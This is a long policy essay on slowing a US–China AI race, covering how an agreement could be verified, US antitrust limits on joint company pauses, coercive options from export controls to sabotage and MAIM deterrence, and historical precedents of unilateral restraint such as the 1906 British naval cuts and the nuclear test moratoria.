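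Plan A also has to slow algorithmic progress. If 1.5 percent of the world's chips stay hidden and algorithms improve threefold a year, the hidden chips could do the work of today's entire stock in a little under four years. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a hidden Chinese project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two figures measure different things, but a decade is plausible only if the project gets much less help from new algorithms. In the debate over the plan, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published, one critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. At half the usual rate, the hidden chips would match today's stock in under eight years.

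The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win at less than 10 percent in its scenario, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader of its blog objected that China might sign anyway, because a deal that slows the United States helps China even if its secret project fails. The objection has some force, because if China expected to lose the race, it would benefit from the deal even though its official companies would also have to slow down. A Chinese signature would therefore be weak evidence that China meant to comply, and the United States would have to rely on the inspections.

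### Settling disputes and ending the deal

Inspections will also produce false alarms. If inspectors wrongly report a violation in 5 percent of cases without one, then with the same 20 percent starting suspicion, about 22 percent of alarms would be false. An agreement that collapsed at the first alarm would be unlikely to last, so the two sides need a procedure for responding to alarms, such as a deadline for an explanation, followed by a second inspection using different methods and a limited response before a full one.

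*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A lacks such a procedure. In the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's new training method, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. This bargaining is backed by what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the other's AI computers if it is willing to lose its own. The critic notes that radar can detect incoming nuclear missiles, but a government would have to rely on experts who disagree with each other to judge whether a rival's AI research had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also destroy everyone's computers to gain an advantage. Kokotajlo replies that transparency and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation, and that his group would welcome a better procedure. He may be right, but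 a government would want to see the procedure before deciding whether to sign.

The agreement also has to state when its limits end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a record of solving safety problems over many years and broadly agree on what works, with strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. Astral Codex Ten puts more emphasis on the risk of waiting too long. Arms control agreements often collapse, as New START did, while hidden projects advance and chips improve, so Plan A aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

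This disagreement affects what should happen to the chips. Plan A lets the stock of chips grow because a small secret project then falls further behind the legal ones. But *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* relays an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra computing power "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn all of it to building better AI if the deal collapsed. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would remove this danger, and Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Kokotajlo concedes that such a plan might be as good as his own or better, but notes that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter far more in a world with few others. Letting the stock grow is the better choice only if secret cheating is a greater danger than a government openly walking out. Given how often treaties end with one side leaving,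 limiting the growth of the stock seems the better default.

### Getting companies to agree at home

Companies in one country could use the same stages and auditors, and their government could enforce the agreement. But they may not be free to make it on their own. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, a court might see competitors conspiring to limit what they sell. An agreement to cap research computing would restrict products less directly, but it would still be a promise not to compete on innovation. A good motive may not make such agreements legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its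 ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Informal approval from the White House would not be enough either, because customers and state governments can bring their own antitrust cases, and private plaintiffs can collect triple damages.

The safest solution is a law that imposes the same limit on every company, and companies may lobby for one together. Congress could also exempt a narrow agreement that a regulator supervises. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defense for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, but the law is meant to secure production, so using it to slow production down would invite a challenge. Without any of these, each company can still restrain itself independently and publish what it is doing. Promising to slow down if its competitors do is risky, since that can look like an invitation to collude.

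Any exemption will also make people suspicious. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a hostile blog post, accuses Amodei of seeking an antitrust waiver for the leading companies and rules against the openly available models that compete with them. The post offers little evidence about his motives, but established companies could use a safety agreement to keep out newcomers. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the exemption an expiry date, limiting it to specific safety measures and excluding any discussion of prices or customers.

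Even a lawful agreement among American companies would not amount to an offer to China. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the pause Anthropic has discussed would depend on verified participation by both countries, but it is also part of a company strategy that includes defense work and political advocacy. Beijing would have good reason to want the American government to sign any agreement.

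### What is left to offer after going first

A leader that has already paused might seem to have given away the thing it wanted to trade. Whether it has depends on what the rival expects to happen if it refuses. Suppose another six months of American restraint is worth 10 to China, accepting limits of its own would cost it 4, and it sees a probability p that the Americans will continue anyway. Accepting is worthwhile for China only if

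(1 − p) × 10 ≥ 4,

so p can be at most 60 percent. If China thinks there is an 80 percent chance of continued American restraint, it does better to refuse and enjoy the pause for free.

The first act of restraint therefore needs an end date, and the rival has to believe that the pause will end then. The leader can then offer an extension, which the rival doesn't already have. Osgood's advice to persist still applies up to that date, but persisting indefinitely would remove the rival's reason to respond. The leader can also offer things its pause didn't include, such as inspections of its data centers, access to its models or a ceiling that lets the rival catch up.

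Going first uses up some of the margin that makes a staged exchange safe. If the United States had a six-month lead and paused alone for three months, it would enter the talks with only its reserve, and even the 0.8 months at risk in stage 2 would cut into that. If it instead worked at half pace for two months, it would lose one month of its lead and still have two months above its reserve, just enough to cover the most it could lose in the full pause. But two months may be too short for Beijing to reply. Six months at half pace would give Beijing more time but leave no margin for the exchange, unless China had begun to slow down by then or the United States had decided it could accept a tie.

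## Keeping coercive measures in reserve

If the rival refuses the offer and keeps racing, the leader can return to its normal pace. It can also try to slow the rival down, with measures ranging from tighter export controls to an attack on data centers. It has to plan these measures before its restraint begins, because the milder ones may take longer to work than the restraint can last, and the faster ones could start a war.

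For the United States facing China, the main options look roughly like this:

| Measure | How fast it works | Whether Washington can reverse it | Retaliation it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter export controls | Days for rented computing power, months or years for chips and the machines that make them | The rules, yes; China's switch to its own suppliers, no | Limits on mineral exports, bans on American products |
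| Cutting trade | Days to impose, months to hurt | Partly, since lost customers and suppliers may not return | The same in kind, plus minerals |
| Sabotage of AI projects | Quickly, after long preparation | It can stop, but can't undo the damage | Sabotage of American projects, possibly worse |
| Attacks on data centers | Hours | No | War with a nuclear power |

### What each measure would do

Export controls are the obvious first choice because China makes few advanced AI chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that American production in 2026 will be equivalent to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei.

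But China keeps the chips it already has. Suppose its stock of AI computing power would double in a year, with half the growth coming from imports that Washington could stop. A complete ban would leave China with only 10 percent less computing power after four months than it would otherwise have had, and 25 percent less after a year. Closing Chinese companies' accounts with foreign cloud providers would work much faster, but it would affect only the computing power they rent.

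Washington can lift a control as easily as it imposes one, but China's response is harder to reverse. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and other companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* concludes that the controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. By September 2025 China's internet regulator was telling companies not to buy Nvidia chips at all, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* recounts. Chinese AI companies still describe the chip shortage as a major constraint, so a cutoff would hurt them, but the threat of one is weaker now that China's government is willing to go without some of the chips.

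Controls also need allies' support, since Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies make much of the chipmaking equipment and most of the best chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the present controls with those the United States and its allies imposed on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and argues that the task is harder today.

Cutting trade more broadly would put pressure on the Chinese government without directly slowing its AI, and it would be expensive. McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026) puts the cost of a full break at more than $1 trillion in lost sales for the United States over a decade. China can also retaliate. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026) argues that the West could perhaps have forced China to change course 15 years ago, but China now has the leverage because it can limit exports of strategic minerals.

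The events of 2025 support this. The United States and China escalated their restrictions on each other and then negotiated to roll them back. By the end of the year, Washington was declining to punish Chinese cyberespionage with new controls for fear of upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). Beijing could reasonably conclude that it can outlast a trade threat.

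Sabotage might slow a project without stopping it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace.

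Secret sabotage can delay a rival's project, but it can't persuade the rival's government to accept an agreement if that government doesn't know who is responsible or what would make the attacks stop. If the leader tells the rival, the sabotage is no longer secret, and the rival may feel obliged to retaliate.

An open attack on data centers would be faster and far more dangerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. A smaller attack would leave much of the rival's program intact and give the rival a strong reason to continue it.

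A company acting alone has almost none of these options. It can deny its models to customers who copy them, and it can ask its government for tougher controls. If several American companies jointly cut off a competitor that refused to slow down, they would risk breaking antitrust law.

### What Iraq did after the attack on its reactor

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce material for a bomb. In a 2011 study, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to reconstruct what happened next.

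Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack had mixed effects. Iraq lost the reactor and had to take a slower, more difficult route to a weapon. But Iraq had no full nuclear weapons program before the attack, and Saddam Hussein secretly started one afterward. The program was very inefficient, yet within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. She concluded that preventive attacks can increase the long-term danger from the country attacked.

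If its data centers were bombed, the Chinese government might react the same way, by giving AI a higher priority and spreading its chips among small hidden sites. Such sites are the hardest for inspectors to find, so an attack could make a later agreement much harder to verify.

One case proves little, and Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. A ten-year delay would also be an enormous success in AI, where a lead may be only six months. A better reason to doubt that such an attack would work on China is that China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which neither Iraq nor Syria had.

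### A standing threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage is present from the start rather than kept as a last resort. They reason that rivals would rather sabotage a superintelligence project than be overpowered by its owner or endangered by an AI that nobody controls. If every government expects this, none should bid for dominance. Rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and wider hostilities, so the target would have several chances to back down.

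The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack would have brought devastating retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the conditions that made that standoff stable are missing here. Like the critic of Plan A, they note that a missile launch is easier to recognize than a dangerous advance in AI, which comes in small steps. A government could also usually tell who had launched a missile, and was nearly certain that its own retaliation would succeed. With a cyberattack on a data center, it can't be sure who is responsible or whether the attack will work. China's leaders might also prefer risking American superintelligence to launching such an attack, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

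MIRI adds that delay is a weak threat against a government that expects to win everything if it succeeds. To deter such a government, a rival would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which makes escalation more likely. MIRI also finds the proposal's reasoning circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when sabotage is justified. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise treats the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress as a central weakness.

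An agreement reached through the first two steps would largely solve this problem, because inspectors would already be in the data centers. But the leader turns to coercion when the rival has refused the agreement, so it has to rely on spies.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several of these objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the danger of a mistaken or panicky attack comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line and note that most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to act. They don't think a red line has to be exact, since governments can deter each other with some ambiguity and clarify their positions as they go. If all else fails, they say, a government can use a minor act of sabotage to signal that its target has gone too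 far.

They are right that a race would frighten governments with or without a doctrine. But their red line has become harder to apply since they proposed it. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so the change to full automation may not involve a step that outsiders could recognize. Another problem, raised by Mazarr, is that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to prevent the attack, so each side would have reason to strike early on poor evidence.

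Better security would make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects become very difficult to hack, the threat would depend on missiles alone. MAIM's supporters therefore want governments to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation. Mazarr instead wants both countries to disperse and protect their data centers and formally promise not to attack each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors making AI systems resilient.

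Mazarr's promise fits the three-step strategy better than MAIM does. Few people in Beijing are likely to believe that Washington would bomb Chinese data centers over an ambiguous training run, so Washington would give up little by promising not to. The promise might also make Beijing less afraid of what the United States would do with its lead.

### Pressure that ends when the rival agrees

The threat of throttling that Simon Goldstein and Salib proposed in October 2026 is milder, and would accompany the offer of a pacing deal. Throttling would restrict the flow of chips or other trade, and Washington can adjust such a restriction, which it can't do with an air raid. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject a permanent second place, so the threat would have to support an offer of near equality, so that China would lose ground only by refusing.

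The earlier example of a leader offering to extend its pause shows what the threat has to add. An extension was worth 10 to China, its own limits would cost it 4, and p was the chance that the Americans would keep holding back anyway. Now let throttling cost China k. China thinks it will happen with probability q if it refuses the deal and r if it accepts. Accepting is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × 10 + (q − r) × k ≥ 4.

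If p is 80 percent, China refuses without a threat, because the first term is only 2. With k = 5, a threat changes the answer if q exceeds r by at least 40 percentage points. A 70 percent chance of throttling after a refusal and a 20 percent chance after an agreement would be enough. If China thinks the chance after an agreement is 50 percent, it refuses, even though the threat is just as believable.

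So a promise to stop is as important as the threat, and recent American policy makes such a promise hard to believe. Many commitments in the trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025 were reversible or expired on a set date (Heritage Foundation, 2026). Washington has since tightened, loosened and argued over its chip controls. In December 2026, Rhodium Group thought Washington would most likely take a middle course between bargaining and strict enforcement. That may be sensible policy, but it gives Beijing little idea what it would get for agreeing.

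Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, approaches the problem using the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A *threat* is a promise to punish someone in a way that would also hurt the punisher, so the target may doubt it. A *warning* describes what one would do anyway, given one's interests. A country that says it will defend its own territory is giving a warning. If it says it will use nuclear weapons to defend an ally, it is making a threat, because it might not want to follow through when the time comes.

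In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler recommends pressuring a rival, through warnings where possible, to accept an arrangement that benefits both sides, in which AI helps build defenses that neither can overcome. In his illustration, cooperation is worth 95 to each side, while a contest for dominance is worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser. The rival's analysts can see the danger of continuing the contest, so the pressure would have some support inside its government. If the rival understood the offer and still refused, more military preparation would be a natural response rather than a punishment.

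Refusal is weaker evidence of hostility than this implies, because a government may want the same outcome but not trust the other side to deliver it. Distinguishing warnings from threats is still useful for planning. The leader needs no one's help to carry out a warning such as "If you have not joined us by October, we will go back to full speed." A threat such as "We will stop all trade with you" is less credible, because Beijing has seen Washington retreat from trade restrictions before.

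A warning to resume racing works only if racing against a rival is better for the leader than holding back alone. In the assurance game used earlier, when the rival races, the leader gets 2 from racing and 0 from holding back, so it would resume. But if the leader has said publicly that an all-out race will probably kill everyone, and believes it, resuming may leave it no better off, and the rival can ignore the warning. A leader therefore can't stress the danger of racing as much as possible and also expect its warning to be fully believed. Lifland's fallback of resuming as slowly as possible without losing is easier to believe for this reason.

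### Why a rival may refuse even a serious threat

Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop a rival from starting something, from *compellence*, which aims to make it change what it is already doing. Compellence is usually harder because the country that gives in has to reverse itself in public, often by a deadline someone else has set, while a deterred country can do nothing and say it never meant to act.

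Todd Sechser, a political scientist, collected 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behavior and threatened to use force. He and Matthew Fuhrmann later counted a threat as successful if the target met the demands without the challenger having to use significant force. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and states without them about 32 percent.

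These figures are not a forecast for AI. States tend to make open military threats in difficult disputes, and quiet hints that worked may have left no record. But many of the targets were much weaker than the states threatening them, which is not true of China relative to the United States.

Research on economic pressure is only slightly more encouraging. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues judged sanctions at least partly successful in about a third of the cases they studied. In 1997, Robert Pape reexamined 40 of the cases they had counted as successes and accepted only five. Daniel Drezner found that countries readily sanction adversaries but get smaller concessions from them than from friends, because adversaries expect more future conflicts and worry that conceding now will weaken them later.

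Sechser gives a similar explanation for why strong states so often fail. Suppose a demand would cost the target 4 and resisting would cost it 6. The target should give in. But if it sees a 60 percent chance that giving in will bring a second demand of the same size, the expected cost of yielding is

4 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4,

and it resists. The stronger the challenger, the more easily it can come back for more. Compensation worth 0.5 would be enough to change the target's mind, but a challenger confident in its strength may not realize that it needs to offer any.

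Beijing would have good reason to think this way about AI. A demand to limit training runs could lead to demands about chip factories, research and then military systems. Washington can make this less likely by putting everything it wants into one agreement, accepting the same limits itself and giving China something that would be lost if Washington made new demands. Where it can, it should also ask China not to start things. A ban on training runs larger than any so far is closer to deterrence than an order to shut down a running project.

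The side making the threat has also just finished restraining itself, which may lead the rival to think it dislikes confrontation. Say the rival starts out thinking there is an even chance that the leader is resolute. If 60 percent of resolute leaders and 90 percent of irresolute ones would restrain themselves first, seeing restraint lowers that chance to

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 40 percent.

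This is a modest loss, and it may be smaller in practice. Daryl Press studied several crises of the 1930s and the Cold War and found that leaders judged a threat mainly by the other side's current power and interests, and paid little attention to its past behavior. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo later found that countries that had backed down in one dispute were more likely to face another. But those countries had given way in a confrontation, which a leader in AI does not do if it pauses at a time of its own choosing, keeps its chips and staff together, and restarts on the date it announced.

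### When the threat discredits the restraint

A leader can solve this problem by making its threat very visible, but restraint proves less about the leader's intentions the more useful it is as an excuse for coercion. If Washington announces a pause along with a list of punishments for refusing to match it, Beijing may see the pause as preparation for the punishments. Even an exploitative government would gladly pause for two months if a rejected offer helped it bring its allies into a trade war.

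Beijing has already interpreted American calls for restraint this way. Qi (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts saw the American advocates and opponents of slowing down as agreeing on the main goal of containing China. Chinese state media might have reported this whatever Amodei wrote, but he gave them evidence for this view by requesting tighter chip controls in the same essay as his call for restraint. The threats also began before the restraint, as China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) appeared in late July, seven weeks before the essay.

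A different difficulty is that a country cannot hold in reserve measures it has already imposed. Controls like those Amodei wants, which would stay in place whatever China does, make q and r equal in the inequality above, so the term disappears. If the United States adopts all of his chip controls at the start and China still refuses to cooperate, the next steps available are a wider trade war and sabotage, which are more dangerous and less credible as threats.

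Washington could restore the difference by offering to relax its controls in return for Chinese limits. A Carnegie Endowment publication (2026) firmly rejects trading chips for safety commitments, although it welcomes talks on extreme risks. There is a real case against relaxing the controls early, because China would have more chips to race with if the deal failed. As a compromise, Washington could keep its present controls, state that they are not a response to China's AI policy, and reserve specific additional controls to impose only if China refuses. The additions would have to be large enough to matter but small enough that Washington could do without them.

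*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends applying maximum pressure during targeted dialogue. It argues that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, that two agreements followed within nine months of it, and that China's leaders have had no comparable experience. But the crisis frightened both governments by showing them a danger they shared. A serious AI accident would be a closer parallel than any sanction, because tariffs and chip bans show China only that the United States wants to hold it back.

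### When to decide

Coercion has to begin while there is still time for it to work. If restraint can last t months and a measure needs d months to take effect, the leader must decide by month

t − d.

If the leader has a six-month lead, keeps three months of it in reserve, and works at half its rival's pace, it has a budget of six months. A coercive measure that takes four months then requires a decision by month 2. With a twelve-month budget, the deadline is month 8.

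Month 2 is too early, because a willing Chinese government might need four or five months to agree on a reply. If a willing rival needs a months to answer, the leader can wait for the answer and still have time for coercion only if

a + d ≤ t.

With four months for each, restraint has to last at least eight months. The same three-month lead lasts that long if the leader works at 62.5 percent of the rival's pace instead of 50 percent, since 3 / (1 − 0.625) = 8. A leader that may need to coerce its rival should therefore restrain itself less at the start than one that is prepared only to resume.

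Preparing coercive measures in advance can also shorten d. If drafting rules and persuading allies take two of the four months, officials who do this before the restraint begins can wait until month 4 of a six-month budget, or month 10 of a twelve-month one, to decide. But drafts leak, and a leaked plan for sanctions would make the pause look like the maneuver Beijing suspects. Officials could reduce the damage by preparing sanctions relief in as much detail as the sanctions.

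Estimates of d are also likely to be too low. Washington can sign an order in a day, but the ban on imported chips in the earlier example had reduced China's computing power by only 10 percent after four months. That might be enough to change a government's calculations, but it would do little to protect a lead. With a six-month budget, only measures such as closing cloud accounts are fast enough to slow China directly. The leader would be relying on the other measures to change the Chinese government's calculations.

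The rule assumes that the leader keeps holding back while the pressure takes effect. If the leader instead returns to the rival's pace on the day it decides to coerce, as in Lifland's fallback, the lead stops shrinking and the leader can wait however long the measure takes to work. Resuming takes perhaps a month, which is why the earlier plan for reading China's reply could leave that decision until the end of month 5. But both sides are then racing while they wait, and the leader accepts the danger that its restraint was supposed to reduce.

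### Whether to announce the deadline

A known end date for the pause gives the rival a reason to decide. NATO used a date this way in 1979, when it offered Moscow talks while scheduling new missiles for 1983.

If there is a date, the rival also knows how long it can stall. It might do nothing for five months and then propose talks about talks. If the leader responds by extending its half-pace restraint by two months, it loses one of its three months in reserve and may face the same proposal again. The leader should extend only if the rival has started a limit that outsiders can check, and only for as long as that limit lasts. If the rival merely promises to start one soon, the leader should extend by no more than the few days needed to confirm it.

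The rival can also use the time to prepare. In May 2020 the United States announced rules that would cut Huawei off from its main chip supplier, with 120 days' grace for orders already in production. Huawei used those months to stockpile chips. Four months' warning of new chip controls would probably lead China to stockpile too, and could leave it with more chips at the deadline than it would otherwise have bought.

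At worst, the rival might strike first. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that an American measure will follow the deadline, and that it would lose 20 by starting a conflict before then. If it would lose 6 from the measure, its expected loss from waiting is only 3, so it waits. If it would lose 60, its expected loss is 30, and attacking first looks better. A dated threat of chip controls is therefore fairly safe, but a dated threat to destroy data centers could cause the war it was meant to avoid. Taiwan makes this more worrying because most of the best chips come from there and because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, an AI race would already make a crisis over the island more likely to become a war.

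It is probably best to announce when the pause will end and leave the timing of any further measures open. The end date is a warning that the leader can carry out alone, and it gives China little reason to stockpile or attack. Washington can tell Beijing privately that a refusal would also lead to tighter controls, and what would prevent or end them. If Washington does impose the controls, they should take effect the day it announces them.

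## Past arms races in which one side restrained itself first

Governments have tried restraining themselves first in earlier arms races, and six attempts are documented well enough to compare. Two look like successes: Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963, and the American and Soviet withdrawal of battlefield nuclear weapons in autumn 1991. The other four ended in refusal, betrayal or a very late reply: Britain's cut in battleship building before 1907, the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, and Gorbachev's test moratorium of 1985 to 1987.

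For each case, anyone planning a similar step would want to know what the first mover gave up, whether it needed what it gave up, and whether the rival could verify the restraint. They would also want to know what the rival did in return, how soon, and whether it would have done the same anyway.

### Fewer battleships for The Hague

In July 1906 Britain's new Liberal government cut the shipbuilding program it had inherited. According to Hansard's official record of the debate, *Navy Estimates, 1906-7* (1906), the navy would start three battleships that year instead of four, all of the new, much more powerful Dreadnought type. It would also start two ocean-going destroyers instead of five and eight submarines instead of twelve. These cuts reduced the eventual cost of the year's new ships from about £9.3 million to £6.8 million. For the following year the government planned two large armored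 ships instead of four, and would add a third only if the coming peace conference at The Hague failed to agree on limits.

Britain followed most of Osgood's rules half a century before he wrote them. It announced the cut, explained its purpose, invited others to respond and kept its ability to build more. Germany could check the cut easily, since a battleship took about two years to build and was hard to hide.

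But Edmund Robertson, the minister who presented the plan, also had to reassure Parliament, so he told members that the naval chiefs considered British strength overwhelming and that foreign navies seemed to have progressed less than expected. Germans could reasonably conclude that Britain was giving up ships it didn't need. Arthur Lee, speaking for the opposition, warned that influential people abroad already suspected Britain, with its worldwide empire, of trying to restrict its rivals' legitimate growth. He added that the war minister had promised to lead the way in disarmament and then almost immediately described a larger force for service overseas.

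Germany took nine months to answer, and refused. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) reported that Chancellor Bülow had told the Reichstag his government could find no formula for limiting armaments. The Auckland Star's *The Hague Conference* (1907) reported that when the conference met that summer, the German delegate said the question was not pressing, and France regarded it as academic. The delegates passed a resolution in favor of considering the matter further, and Britain built the third ship. In total, Britain had given up two of the eight large ships it had planned over two years.

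Britain also knew less about German ships than Germany knew about the British cut. In May 1907, the MP Carlyon Bellairs complained that the Admiralty had no authentic information about the guns on six large ships that Germany had started or was about to start (Hansard 1907). In July he said that each country's program for the year had three large ships, but that the German ships would carry 38 to 44 heavy guns in total and the British ships 30 (Hansard 1907).

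Germany had reason to refuse even if it understood the offer. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, points out that the Dreadnought made every earlier battleship obsolete, which eliminated Britain's existing advantage. A freeze would have kept Germany in second place just when it had a chance to catch up. The German parliament had passed a law enlarging the fleet before Britain announced its cut, so it is hard to argue that British restraint caused the German buildup. In 1908 Germany increased its building rate to four large ships a year, and in 1909 Britain ordered eight. The great powers did not agree to limit battleships until the naval conference of 1921–22.

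### Three halts to nuclear testing

A halt to nuclear tests is the closest historical parallel to a pause in training AI models, because it leaves existing weapons in place and slows the development of better ones. Gorbachev defended his moratorium by arguing that nobody can upgrade nuclear weapons without tests (Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986)). The superpowers tried a halt three times, and each attempt affected how they judged the next.

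The Soviet Union was the first to halt nuclear tests, at the end of March 1958. It had just finished a series of tests, while the United States and Britain had tests scheduled, so Moscow gave up little by halting and embarrassed its rivals. The halt put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The Americans and British went ahead with their tests, and the Soviets carried out some more. From November 1958 all three countries stopped testing, without a treaty.

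This moratorium lasted 34 months and slowed weapons research. Time reported in 1959 that it was seriously hindering American work on compact weapons with less fallout, and that President Eisenhower had extended it over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. Nobody could fully verify compliance, because small underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes and the governments could not agree on inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, one reason for the deadlock was that Soviet leaders feared inspectors might expose how far they had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons they could deliver.

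By the summer of 1961, some American officials suspected the Soviets of testing in secret. On August 30 Moscow announced that it would resume testing. It had carried out three tests by September 5, when Kennedy ordered American underground tests to restart, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Over about two months the Soviets exploded more than fifty devices, including a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever tested. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers had evidently been preparing during the moratorium. Khrushchev blamed Western threats over Germany (Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). The Berlin crisis was real, but it doesn't explain the long preparation.

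Kennedy tried again on June 10, 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington. He announced talks in Moscow on a test ban and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Khrushchev later called it the greatest speech by an American president since Roosevelt. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On July 25, American, British and Soviet negotiators initialed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

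In a 1967 article, "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni interpreted these events as a real-life trial of Osgood's ideas. In his account, the speech began a series of reciprocal steps. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, Khrushchev announced a halt to strategic bomber production, and Kennedy later approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union. Etzioni thought the pattern supported the theory that gestures can reduce tension. By autumn the exchange was stalling. US officials worried that public hopes were rising too fast, West Germany objected, and an election was approaching.

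The Belfer Center considers Etzioni's account incomplete because the initiatives continued under President Johnson. Its examples are reciprocal cuts in defense budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of material for bombs.

There are good reasons to doubt that Kennedy's pledge caused the treaty. The two governments had already agreed to the Moscow talks that he announced in the same speech (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). About half a year earlier, Khrushchev had written to him that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all" (American University's *JFK's AU Speech*, 2013). The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. The public was also alarmed about radioactive fallout, and the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits that alarm with forcing the negotiations.

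The split between Moscow and Beijing was another possible cause. A Chinese delegation held bitter, unsuccessful talks in Moscow in the same month as the test ban negotiators were there, and a Soviet government that had given up on China had less to lose by dealing with Washington. The quarrel could also have made concessions harder. The 1964 debate *Two Views of the World Scene* raised the concern that the Chinese would accuse Soviet leaders of abandoning communist solidarity if they followed the course Etzioni recommended.

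The best evidence for Kennedy's influence is that Khrushchev accepted a partial test ban on July 2, 1963, three weeks after the speech, although Moscow had rejected one in August 1962. Etzioni's account could explain this change, but so could the Soviet quarrel with China. The speech probably helped Khrushchev conclude a deal he already had several reasons to want.

The pledge required little sacrifice, because both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests by the end of 1962 and neither urgently needed another. It was also easy to check, because an explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect. The treaty left underground tests legal, which avoided the dispute over inspections but let the arms race continue. Most American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after 1963.

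The Soviet Union gave up much more in Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing. It began on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and he renewed it repeatedly until February 1987. Bidgood and Revill count more than 20 American tests during these 19 months. Reagan declined to join and instead invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada.

Washington had several reasons to refuse. It was still building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had nearly finished its own and seemed to have completed an unusually large number of tests just before the moratorium. Reagan also wanted to protect his planned missile defense. His officials suspected that the moratorium was aimed at it, and Bidgood and Revill found some support for this in Soviet papers. Gorbachev also gave Reagan little notice, writing to him privately only a day before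 going public. The former American ambassador Jack Matlock described this as typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement.

Officials also remembered the moratorium that had collapsed in 1961 and, according to Matlock, were determined "never to be taken in again". That made the new moratorium harder to believe, even though the Soviet Union now had a leader a generation younger than Khrushchev.

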